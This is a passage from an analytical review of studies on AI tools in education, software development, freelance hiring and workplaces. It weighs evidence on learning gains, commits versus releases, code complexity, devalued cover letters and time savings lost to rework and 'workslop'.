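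*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost saw no clear findings in the study and was still holding back the wider launch. The provost's reading seems fair. The trial is a reason to be cautious about switching on such a tool without further support, but it is weak evidence that using the tool lowered anyone's grade.

A larger university trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that ask questions, and simulated business partners for role-play. The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools immediately and which would wait a term, and compared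 exam scores with those from earlier years. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59).

Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design the tools. Maryland's instructors had some freedom too, since they could choose the course materials and switch the assistant from giving answers to guiding students towards them. Bartanen notes that only two of them ended the term with the guiding mode on. In Li and colleagues' trial, most instructors made students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. This difference is a plausible explanation, but neither trial tested it by randomly assigning classes to one design or the other.

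### Does AI take away the practice?

A common explanation for harm from AI tutors is lost practice. A student who gets the answer from a chatbot finishes the exercise without the effort that would have taught them something. This would be substitution in the classification used here. Researchers can test the explanation by having one group study with AI and another without, then testing everyone without AI.

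The clearest support comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Oreopoulos and Low summarise. Some high school students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. They solved more practice problems than the others but did worse in a later exam without GPT-4. A version that gave tutor-style guidance avoided this harm.

Other trials have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. On later tests taken without AI, those who had used it scored 0.27 SD higher, and the advantage remained a week later. The quality of their essays changed little.

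Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested the explanation more directly. They gave 334 university students either a textbook alone, the textbook with an unrestricted AI tutor, or the textbook with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own. Access to a tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD on average. If lost practice were the main danger, compulsory reading should have protected students, but most of the gain came from the unrestricted tutor.

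The type of work may explain why Fischer and colleagues' result differs from Bastani and colleagues'. Students trying to understand a text learn partly from good explanations, but students practising a method lose the practice if they are given a finished answer. This account would also fit the higher scores of Contractor and Reyes's students on tests of knowledge, but three trials with different students and tools can't establish it.

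Pupils may also learn more from each exercise but do fewer of them. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, ran a field experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district. AI help made pupils more likely to get their next attempt right, but they attempted fewer questions, and the gains on a test a week later were weak. This resembles a partial offset, in which less practice cancels some of the benefit of better explanations.

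Two trials compared AI tutors with human tutors, who can also give away too much of the answer. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It found that learning gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, which it defined as differing by less than 0.25 SD. That margin is almost as large as the effect in Sierra Leone, so the trial could have missed a meaningful advantage for either.

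*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK schools, in which human tutors checked each message the AI drafted and could revise it. Pupils who had received AI-drafted help solved 66.2% of new problems in later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped only by human tutors. The result is encouraging for supervised tutoring but doesn't show how the AI would have done without the tutors' corrections.

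Comparisons without random assignment are weak evidence here because students choose how much AI to use. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, among 26,000 Chinese students, AI users scored about 20% lower in exams than non-users. Students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often. In Arizona, pupils who regularly used an AI maths tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, cautions that the regular users may have been more motivated.

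Together, the trials show that lost practice can cause a reversal when students get unrestricted answers to the exercises they are meant to learn from. They don't support the general claim that studying with AI leaves people less able to work without it. Most of the tests took place within weeks or at the end of a term, and a test of knowledge may not show whether a student now gives up sooner on hard problems.

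### Other people, slow effects and refusals

A trial directly estimates the average effect of being assigned the AI, whether or not people use it. Deployers often need to know this effect, because a school can provide a tutor but can't make every pupil use it. In Sierra Leone, the effect of assignment was 0.26 SD, and the estimated effect of completing the intended 12 hours was 0.38 SD. The larger figure depends on the assumption that assignment helped pupils only through their use of Gemini. In Maryland, the same assumption implies an implausible loss of 2.5 SD per user.

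Random assignment can also reveal effects on people who never use the AI, if researchers measure those effects. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Some teachers received an AI assistant for preparing lessons and assignments, and the others taught as usual. The researchers looked at the teachers' students, about 2,800 in all, who had no part in choosing the tool.

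After ten weeks, students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. Their average exam results did not change, but results fell for students whose teachers' classes had done poorly before the trial. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that weaker teachers used the AI's material without adapting it. This could be another case of substitution, if preparing a lesson helps the teacher teach it. However, the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the material, and teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools.

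Effects on other people are harder to measure when those people deal with both groups. Suppose half the developers in a firm get an agent and send twice as much code to the reviewers they share with the other half. The reviewers fall behind, so developers in both groups wait longer. Comparing the two groups would not reveal the delay. The Copilot trial had this weakness for email.

Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole offices and giving the agent to a different share of staff in each. If the time saved per user shrinks as the share rises, other people's responses are probably reducing the benefit. Such a trial needs many separate offices and would still miss responses from outside them, such as a city council changing its rules for parking appeals after agents become common.

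Trials that last eight weeks of lessons or a term of coursework are also too short to detect effects that build up slowly. In Tennessee, most of the gain came in the second year, when pupils practised most.

Refusals are likely to become more common as people come to depend on AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or a return to tasks that developers don't choose themselves. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that nobody could hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But then some developers would have to give up AI for the whole trial, and more might refuse to take part.

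The refusals are ambiguous evidence. Developers who turn down $50 an hour rather than work without AI must value it, and many may be right that it saves them time. But participants in METR's first trial also believed AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down.

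## Field data from software projects and hiring platforms

Studies that use records of ordinary work avoid the refusals that METR ran into, because nobody has to give up AI to take part. Researchers compare people who adopted a tool with people who did not. They can follow thousands of users for months and see what happens once a tool is common, which a small trial can't show. But people who adopt a new tool differ from those who don't, and they often adopt it at an unusual moment, such as the start of a big project.

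Researchers try to remove these differences with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose software projects that adopt an agent go from 100 commits a month to 150, where a commit is a saved set of changes to the code. Over the same months, similar projects without the agent go from 90 to 110. The adopters gained 50 and the others gained 20, so the estimated effect of the agent is 30 more commits a month. The groups can start at different levels because the method compares only their changes.

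The estimate is right only if the adopters would also have gained 20 commits without the agent. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. That check can miss a team that adopts an agent because it expects a busy month. Its earlier trend would look normal, and its commits would then rise because of both the agent and the extra work.

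An event study estimates the effect of adoption separately for each week or month before and after the date each user began. The estimates before adoption should be close to zero, and the later ones show whether an effect lasts. In a matched event study, researchers also pair each adopter with a non-adopter who had been similarly active.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Demirer and colleagues modelled human review as a weak link. They tested the idea with a matched event study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code. The study combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its Copilot tools.

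The researchers compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Unattended agents take on a whole task and return a pull request, a proposed change for people to review.

The study paired each adopter with a developer who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. The partner had to be active on that date because people tend to adopt tools during busy spells. Choosing partners from the previous year kept out people already using AI privately.

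The table gives average increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is for Docker, a tool without AI that packages software with everything it needs to run. Demirer and colleagues used Docker as a check.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
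| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 12% |

The paper's main result adds together the increases from three generations of AI tools, for a total of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. No single group of developers had the full increases, since some adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others adopted agents in 2025. A manager who expected releases to grow as fast as commits would calculate an offset of 83%, the share of the expected increase that did not occur. This counts as a shortfall because developers still released more than before.

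Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the stages where people still have to review, combine and publish the code. Consistent with this explanation, unattended agents increased pull requests more than commits, probably because they create pull requests themselves and so bypass some of the human work. Longer code is a less convincing explanation, because it would not make commits grow faster than releases, and commits did not get smaller after adoption.

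The Docker figures show how much of an increase might come from people adopting tools when they are busy. Supervised agents had five times Docker's effect on commits, well above what this timing might explain. But it could explain autocomplete's effects, since Docker's adopters had larger increases than autocomplete's in files, pull requests and releases. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, came with a 179% increase in lines changed, although that estimate is very imprecise.

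Docker may help people release software, so Demirer and colleagues treat its figures as an upper limit on the effect of busy spells. But Docker's increases also shrink between writing code and releasing it, which suggests that some of the narrowing comes from the measures, since line counts vary more than release counts. Subtracting Docker's figures from those for supervised agents is a strict test, and it would still leave a wide gap, with 86% more commits and 8% more releases.

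The estimated elasticity of 0.25 between one stage's output and human effort at the next is less certain. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from the autocomplete figures alone, because autocomplete acts directly on only one stage. Starting from the 228% increase in lines, they looked for the two values that best reproduced the five later increases. If busy spells explain much of those increases, the true elasticity could be quite different. They describe the estimate as suggestive, and the general pattern deserves more confidence than the specific number.

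The figures for releases also cover fewer people. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage increase only for developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, which left 3,522 of about 14,000 autocomplete users. These developers are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less from AI. With supervised agents, commits rose by 62% in the most active quarter of developers and by 217% in the least active quarter. Comparing different people could therefore explain part of the gap between commits and releases, but not all of it, because releases also rose less than commits when Demirer and colleagues estimated the effects separately by level of activity.

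The bottleneck may also move as agents improve. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If later agents take over more of the reviewing and publishing, releases could start to catch up with commits.

### More new apps, but no larger audience

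Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether the extra software reached anyone. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps ended in early 2025, and the number then recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no such growth.

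The number of new apps grew, but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals were roughly stable on the App Store and Google Play and kept falling on Chrome. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

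If the number of new apps doubles and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets half as much use. One possible explanation is congestion. AI makes it easier for developers who want an audience to publish, but they all compete for the same users' attention and the same places in search results. The other explanation is that AI makes it worthwhile to publish weaker apps that few people would want anyway. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two.

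The app-store figures are weaker evidence than the event study because they compare the whole market before and after agents arrived, and there is no similar market without AI to show what would have happened otherwise. Three months may also be too short for a good app to become known. An app with nine users may have met its author's goal if the author built it for a family or a small club.

### Faster projects with more complicated code

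AI can also slow a project later by leaving it with code that is harder to maintain. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, tested for this in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They dated each adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's records, then used difference-in-differences to compare these projects with 1,380 similar ones that never added such a file.

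The gain in speed was brief. Commits were 55% higher in the first month and about 15% higher in the second, with no significant gain after that. Over the whole period after adoption, commits averaged only 3% higher, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The signs of harder maintenance lasted longer. Warnings of possible faults from an automated checker rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Both figures are project totals, so they tend to grow as the project does. In a model that adjusted for project size, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having more code, while some of the extra complexity comes from the kind of code that Cursor's users produced.

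This looks like recomplication, but we also need evidence that the added difficulty slowed later work. He et al. found that more warnings or greater complexity in one month reduced the amount of code added in the next. But they calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. The actual increases were far smaller, so recomplication can explain only part of the lost speed.

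The researchers think it highly plausible that many developers stopped using Cursor once the novelty wore off and they ran into its limits. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. That fits the explanation, although people are also more likely to edit settings in months when they are working hard. If developers did give up on Cursor, they lost the benefit because they stopped using it, but the extra complexity remained.

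*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) extended the Cursor study to agents that submit their own pull requests, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor. The study covered 401 "agent-first" projects, which had no trace of an AI editor, and 117 "IDE-first" projects, which had used one before their first pull request from an agent. Each project had received at least ten such pull requests.

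| Average change after adopting agents | Agent-first projects | IDE-first projects |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agent-first projects got a lasting gain in speed. Their commits roughly doubled in the month of adoption, and for the next six months they continued to add between 49% and 109% more lines than expected. IDE-first projects had a small increase in commits that faded after about two months. Code complexity rose in both groups, so the IDE-first projects still had more complicated code after their increase in commits had faded.

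By the sixth month, the estimates for IDE-first projects had turned negative, with 35% fewer commits and 61% fewer lines added. These figures are a reason to follow such projects for longer, but they are weak evidence that agents slowed them down. The data ended in November 2025, so only projects that had adopted agents by May could contribute to the sixth month, and many adopted them later. The IDE-first group was also small, and Agarwal and colleagues found only 73 suitable projects to compare it with.

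Another problem is that complexity in IDE-first projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so an agent can't have caused that difference. Agarwal and colleagues found a few such early differences in warnings and complexity. They do not think these amount to a sustained difference in trend, but they call them concerning. Some of the 43% increase in complexity may therefore be due to the earlier AI editor or to something else about these projects.

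The two groups differed in popularity and activity as well as in their history with AI. The typical IDE-first project had 423 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and 740 pull requests, compared with 68 stars and 122 pull requests for the typical agent-first project. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that large, established projects may be slower to accept an agent's changes because they review them more carefully. If so, agents might have done little to speed up these projects even if nobody there had used AI before.

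Demirer and colleagues found effects that lasted at least 30 weeks, while the gain in the Cursor study disappeared after two months. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Demirer and colleagues followed developers, who can spread their extra work over more projects, whereas the Cursor study followed projects. Most projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new or not yet switched on by default. The study's comparison projects came from the same months and may have used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. The agent-first results also suggest that a quick fade is not typical of agents.

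The data from these projects don't directly measure how long the code takes to maintain. The complexity score was designed for code written by people, and He and colleagues note that it may not suit AI-written code. Borg and colleagues did measure time in their maintainability trial and found no slowdown when new developers extended AI-assisted code. But that trial covered one new feature, while these projects accumulated changes for months. The two findings are compatible if the difficulty comes more from the amount of code than from any single piece of it.

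### Cover letters that no longer inform employers

A tailored cover letter implicitly shows that the applicant thought the job worth the effort, but AI can remove this function. Economists call such a letter a costly signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work.

Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them, was an unusually good place to measure this. In April 2023 it introduced a tool that writes a cover letter for a job post with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it. Employers could not see who had access or which letters the tool had written, but the site recorded both.

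Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than five million bids for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They scored how well each cover letter was tailored to the job post by comparing the distinctive words in each. Before the tool arrived, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher gave the applicant a 17% better chance of being hired.

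Access to the tool made letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored on average. That average includes many workers who seldom used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

After the tool launched, the link between tailored letters and callbacks (private contact from an employer) became 52% weaker. It weakened for letters written without the tool as well as for those written with it, as one would expect if employers could not tell them apart. The change appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs on the site, became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues point out that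 this shift may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no work history to show.

The evidence for the tool's effect on letters is stronger than the evidence for its effect on what employers did afterward. Cui and colleagues estimated the effect on letters by comparing workers with and without access to the tool. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the tool launched, so they had to assume that GPT-4's effect on the two groups had stabilized by then, and they found some support for this. The 52% figure comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, so GPT-4 and other changes that spring could have contributed to it, although the timing suggests the tool was responsible.

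Comparing workers with and without access to the tool may also overstate how much workers gained. Access raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, but this estimate did not hold in every check. If an employer contacts a fixed number of applicants, each extra callback for a tool user takes one away from another applicant. The comparison would then count that callback twice, as a gain for users and a loss for non-users.

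Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site with a different measure. They had a language model judge how closely each letter addressed its job post, and estimated from click records how long each worker spent on it. Before language models became common, a letter one standard deviation more customised improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who put in more effort wrote more customised letters and were more likely to complete the job.

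Once language models were common, employers were willing to pay much less for a customised letter, and customisation no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among letters from the site's own tool, the more customised ones had taken less effort. Two teams that scored letters differently found the same loss of information, so the result probably did not come from either scoring method. But both teams studied the same website, so the finding may not apply to employers who interview every serious candidate.

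### A simulated market without informative letters

These measurements don't show whether employers hired worse workers. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data collected before language models were common. In the model, able workers write better letters because they find it easier, and employers learn to look for good letters. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without letters, so employers chose by price and visible characteristics such as reputation.

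| | Change in the simulated market |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit | −4% |
| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose for two reasons. They tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they can't easily win by bidding less. Reputation is also a poor substitute for a letter, because visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the differences in ability in the model. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

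In the simulation, the main effect is on who gets the work. The total benefit to workers and employers together falls by only 1%, partly because nobody spends time writing letters any more.

The simulated effects have not clearly appeared in the real market. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that total hiring, completed jobs or wages changed after the tool arrived. But real employers still got some information from letters, whereas the simulation removed all of it. A 1.5% fall in jobs filled would also be hard to detect in a few months of data. And the simulation predicts the largest effect on who gets hired, which could change even if the totals stay steady.

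Employers have shifted to judging workers by reputation because AI can't easily fake a work history. But if visible characteristics reveal little about ability, as the model implies, employers have replaced a good signal with a poor one, and capable newcomers have lost their best way to stand out. However, the model infers ability from workers' bids and effort, so an independent test of skill could produce a different result.

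### Which of these losses are self-defeat

The only sizeable reversal among these results that does not depend on a handful of late observations is a simulated one.

| Result | Kind of evidence | Size of the loss | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits grow much more than releases | Measured | Shortfall | Human stages that did not speed up |
| New apps gain no more users in total | Measured, without a comparison market | Shortfall | Congestion or weaker apps |
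| Cursor's gain in speed fades while complexity stays high | Measured; the link between them comes from a model | Most of the gain in commits | Abandonment, with some recomplication |
| IDE-first projects become more complex without a lasting gain | Measured in a small group | No clear gain; possible later reversal | Recomplication, not established |
| Tailored letters predict callbacks less well | Measured | About half of the signal | Substitution |
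| The most able workers are hired less often | Simulated | Reversal for those workers | Substitution |

The gap between commits and releases may reflect limits on people's capacity to review and publish that existed all along. In that case, the agents did not cause the shortfall, and the mistake was to expect more releases. The gap would be self-defeat if dealing with the extra code took reviewers away from work they used to finish. Releases rose on average, so any such effect was too small to cancel the gain for the developers in the study.

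How the cover letters are classified depends on whose purpose counts. For employers, who wanted information about applicants, the result is substitution, because the tool replaced the effort that had supplied that information. For applicants who wanted to stand out, it is congestion, because they lose their advantage as others use the same tool. Applicants who wanted only to save time achieved their purpose.

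The case also involves some regeneration, because employers adapted to the tool by relying on work histories, which made the tool less useful to applicants. The original problem of convincing a stranger is now harder for newcomers. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has measured how many newcomers gave up or how long they took to find a first job.

### What the records leave out

The software studies count what developers produced but not the hours they worked, so they can't show whether there has been a rebound. A developer who makes twice as many commits in the same hours has become more productive, but one who does so by working every evening may only have become busier. Distinguishing the two would require data on the same developers' working hours, which GitHub doesn't have.

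Developers may adopt an agent to publish more often, to learn, or to get through dull work with less effort, and only the first purpose calls for more releases. A project's public files rarely show which purpose its developers had, so any offset calculated from them is a guess.

Much of the work is also hidden in private projects. Demirer et al. could identify only 24% of the people who used GitHub's unattended agent, because the rest used it only on such projects. Companies may review code more strictly than volunteers do, which would catch more faults but could also widen the gap between writing code and releasing it. He et al. expect that companies' training and management could keep people using a tool that volunteers would abandon.

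The hardest problem is that a widely used tool also affects people who don't use it. On Freelancer.com, workers with access to the letter tool submitted 85% of the bids, and employers became more doubtful of all letters, including those from workers who never used it. As in the trials, comparing users with non-users would miss a loss that both groups share. A before-and-after comparison can reveal the loss but can't separate it from the effects of whatever else changed that spring. A hiring site could do better by introducing such a tool in randomly chosen job categories and comparing who gets hired in those categories with who gets hired in the rest.

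## Workplace observation and surveys

Researchers can observe or survey workers to learn how busy they feel and about working hours that are missing from software records. Both methods usually rely on workers' own sense of what their work would have been like without AI.

### A company where work expanded

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) dates their fieldwork from April to December 2025. Ye was regularly on site for eight months, watching people work and attending meetings, and the researchers conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the school, that they had started without a hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work or add to it.

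The researchers found that AI added to employees' work. Employees took on a wider range of tasks, including some that used to belong to colleagues and some that nobody would have attempted before. They also worked during what had been breaks, sending prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening when an idea came to them. And they did several things at once, such as reviewing code or sitting in a meeting while AI worked in the background. They often did this without being asked.

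People spoke of momentum when they described prompting and experimenting, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. Willison, a software developer, recognised the pattern from working on two or three projects in parallel, when he gets a lot done but uses up a day's mental energy in an hour or two.

Ye also described how the extra work could lead to still more work. People produce more with AI, managers and colleagues come to expect the higher output, and that expectation pushes people to take on more. For example, a product manager might start attaching a working prototype to each proposal because an agent can build one in an hour. Once everybody does this, a proposal without a prototype looks unfinished, and the extra hour becomes part of the job. Household appliances raised standards of cleanliness in much the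 same way.

Ye presented the later part of this loop as a risk, saying that expectations "can gradually reset" and a vicious cycle "can form". The evidence is stronger for the first part, in which people who could do more took on more.

Observing one company is a good way to learn how a workload grows, because it can reveal details, such as prompts sent at lunch, that a questionnaire written in advance might have missed. But employees throughout the company had access to AI, so there was no similar group without it to show whether the company would have become busier anyway. Ye and Ranganathan describe the study as in progress, and it doesn't estimate how many hours AI added. It also can't show whether the same thing happens in a hospital or a tax office.

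### Time savings in South Korea

The results of a national survey are less alarming. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers aged 15 to 64 online in May and June 2025. The bank funded the study. Suh and Oh weighted the answers to match the national workforce by occupation, age and sex.

About 37% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. They saved 3.8% of their working time on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half saved almost nothing, some saved more than 20%, and a few lost time. The average saving across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, was 1.4%.

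Suh and Oh asked workers about each of their main tasks separately, which should help them remember. But workers still had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

The survey also asked workers to rate their current output, counting their output before they used AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so workers who saved more time did not tend to produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers used the saved time mainly for leisure during the working day. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after allowing for changes in output.

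The figures only partly support that conclusion. Leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. If people were at work for as long as before, a 3.8% cut in working time should have freed more than an hour, so some of the saving probably went to something other than leisure. The answers about output are also puzzling, because 36% of users said they now produced less. Some of them were still getting used to the tools, but others may have misunderstood the question.

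### Pay, hours and new tasks in Denmark

Researchers can use official records to test whether the time savings people report have changed their pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of earnings and hours. Two research centres funded the project.

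Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. They detected no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

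Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Without the earlier records, researchers using only a 2024 survey could easily have attributed the difference to chatbots.

Some of the same workers reported taking on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. The share was about 8% among users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% among those whose employers had encouraged chatbots, provided them or trained staff to use them. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved generating content, such as drafts and ideas. Checking AI output for quality or compliance was involved in 35%, and fitting AI into existing work, for example by writing a policy on its use, in 26%.

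About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. This is a moved burden, since a pupil who saves time by using AI on an essay may create work for the teacher, who has to work out whether the pupil wrote it.

Official records of working hours would probably miss much of what Ye saw, since a prompt sent over lunch seldom appears in payroll data. The records also end in December 2024, before agents were in wide use. They are good evidence that early chatbots did not noticeably lengthen the paid working week, but they can't show what happens when people supervise several agents at once.

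Diaries of how people spend their day can capture unpaid evening work. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Jiang and colleagues report that the lost leisure was mostly time spent socialising, and they suggest that AI makes an extra hour of work more valuable and easier for employers to monitor. But an occupation can be exposed to AI without its workers using it, and most of the diaries predate ChatGPT. The study is therefore weak evidence about assistants and provides little evidence about agents.

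### Reported savings from agents

The software company JetBrains surveyed its own staff in the summer of 2026, when coding agents were already routine there. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues analysed answers from 412 employees, about 16% of the company, in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026). In 91% of their evaluations, technical staff said an agent had saved them time that week, with a median of 10 hours. JetBrains sells AI coding tools and employs several of the researchers, although the survey invitation specifically asked sceptics of AI to take part.

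The median time saved was 3 hours a week for people who used an agent only to write code and 10 hours for those who also used it for at least two other activities, such as research or planning. Ten hours is far more than the Korean average, but it may not mean a shorter week. Some employees described work they had done only because the agent existed. Of 44 such examples, 36% involved unfamiliar code or subjects, and 25% were jobs that people would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else.

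An engineer who spends 2 hours with an agent on a job that would have taken 12 hours by hand may sincerely report saving 10 hours. But if nobody would have attempted the job without the agent, the engineer's workload has grown by 2 hours. The survey didn't separate these cases, so part of the reported saving may come from work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The company's usage logs also suggest that much of the agents' work doesn't end up in the code. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. The remaining use may have been partly valuable research or planning and partly waste. Of the survey answers about the value of the week's tasks, 59% included experiments and learning that had not yet produced anything tangible.

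Among technical users at JetBrains, 51% said agents had reduced the mental effort of their work and 31% said agents had increased it. People who reported saving more hours were hardly more likely to report less effort. One wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Ye's account of strain therefore fits a substantial minority of these users.

Surveys by software vendors also report that AI saves workers a lot of time, but that they then lose much of it. *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey by Glean, which sells workplace AI tools, of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Workers believed AI saved them about 11 hours a week but lost much of that time to checking output, fixing errors and moving between tools. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* covers a survey of 3,200 business leaders by Workday,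 which makes personnel and finance software. Workday put the loss to rework at nearly 40% of the time saved.

If Workday's figure is right, a firm that expected to keep all the time saved loses almost 40% of it. But both the saving and the loss are people's impressions. A vendor can also benefit from either number, since the saving helps sell AI in general and the loss helps sell a product that promises less rework.

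### Poor work passed on to colleagues

Some of the checking and fixing falls to people who never chose to use AI. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a survey of 1,150 US desk workers in September 2025. BetterUp, which sells coaching and staff development, ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The researchers use "workslop" to mean mostly AI-generated work that appears to complete a task but lacks the substance to be useful.

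About 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admitted sending it at least some of the time.

Only part of the two hours is due to AI. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees wrote poor memos and slides long before they had chatbots. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, Liebscher, one of the researchers, says each case takes about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. That is about a sixth of the total. If BetterUp's cost estimate counts the full two hours, as it appears to, the extra cost of AI would be about $1.5 million a year instead of $9 million.

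The firm's net loss also depends on how much time the sender saved. If an employee saves an hour on a report and a colleague spends two hours on it, of which 20 minutes are extra, the firm is still 40 minutes ahead, an offset of 33%. Counting the full two hours would wrongly turn this into a large reversal.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints among Microsoft staff. The researchers, from Microsoft and two universities, asked employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of about 990 respondents, 19% described senders who saved effort by leaving the checking, cutting or interpreting to the reader. Some objected to labels with requests to verify AI-generated text, and one called this "subcontracting the work to ME!"

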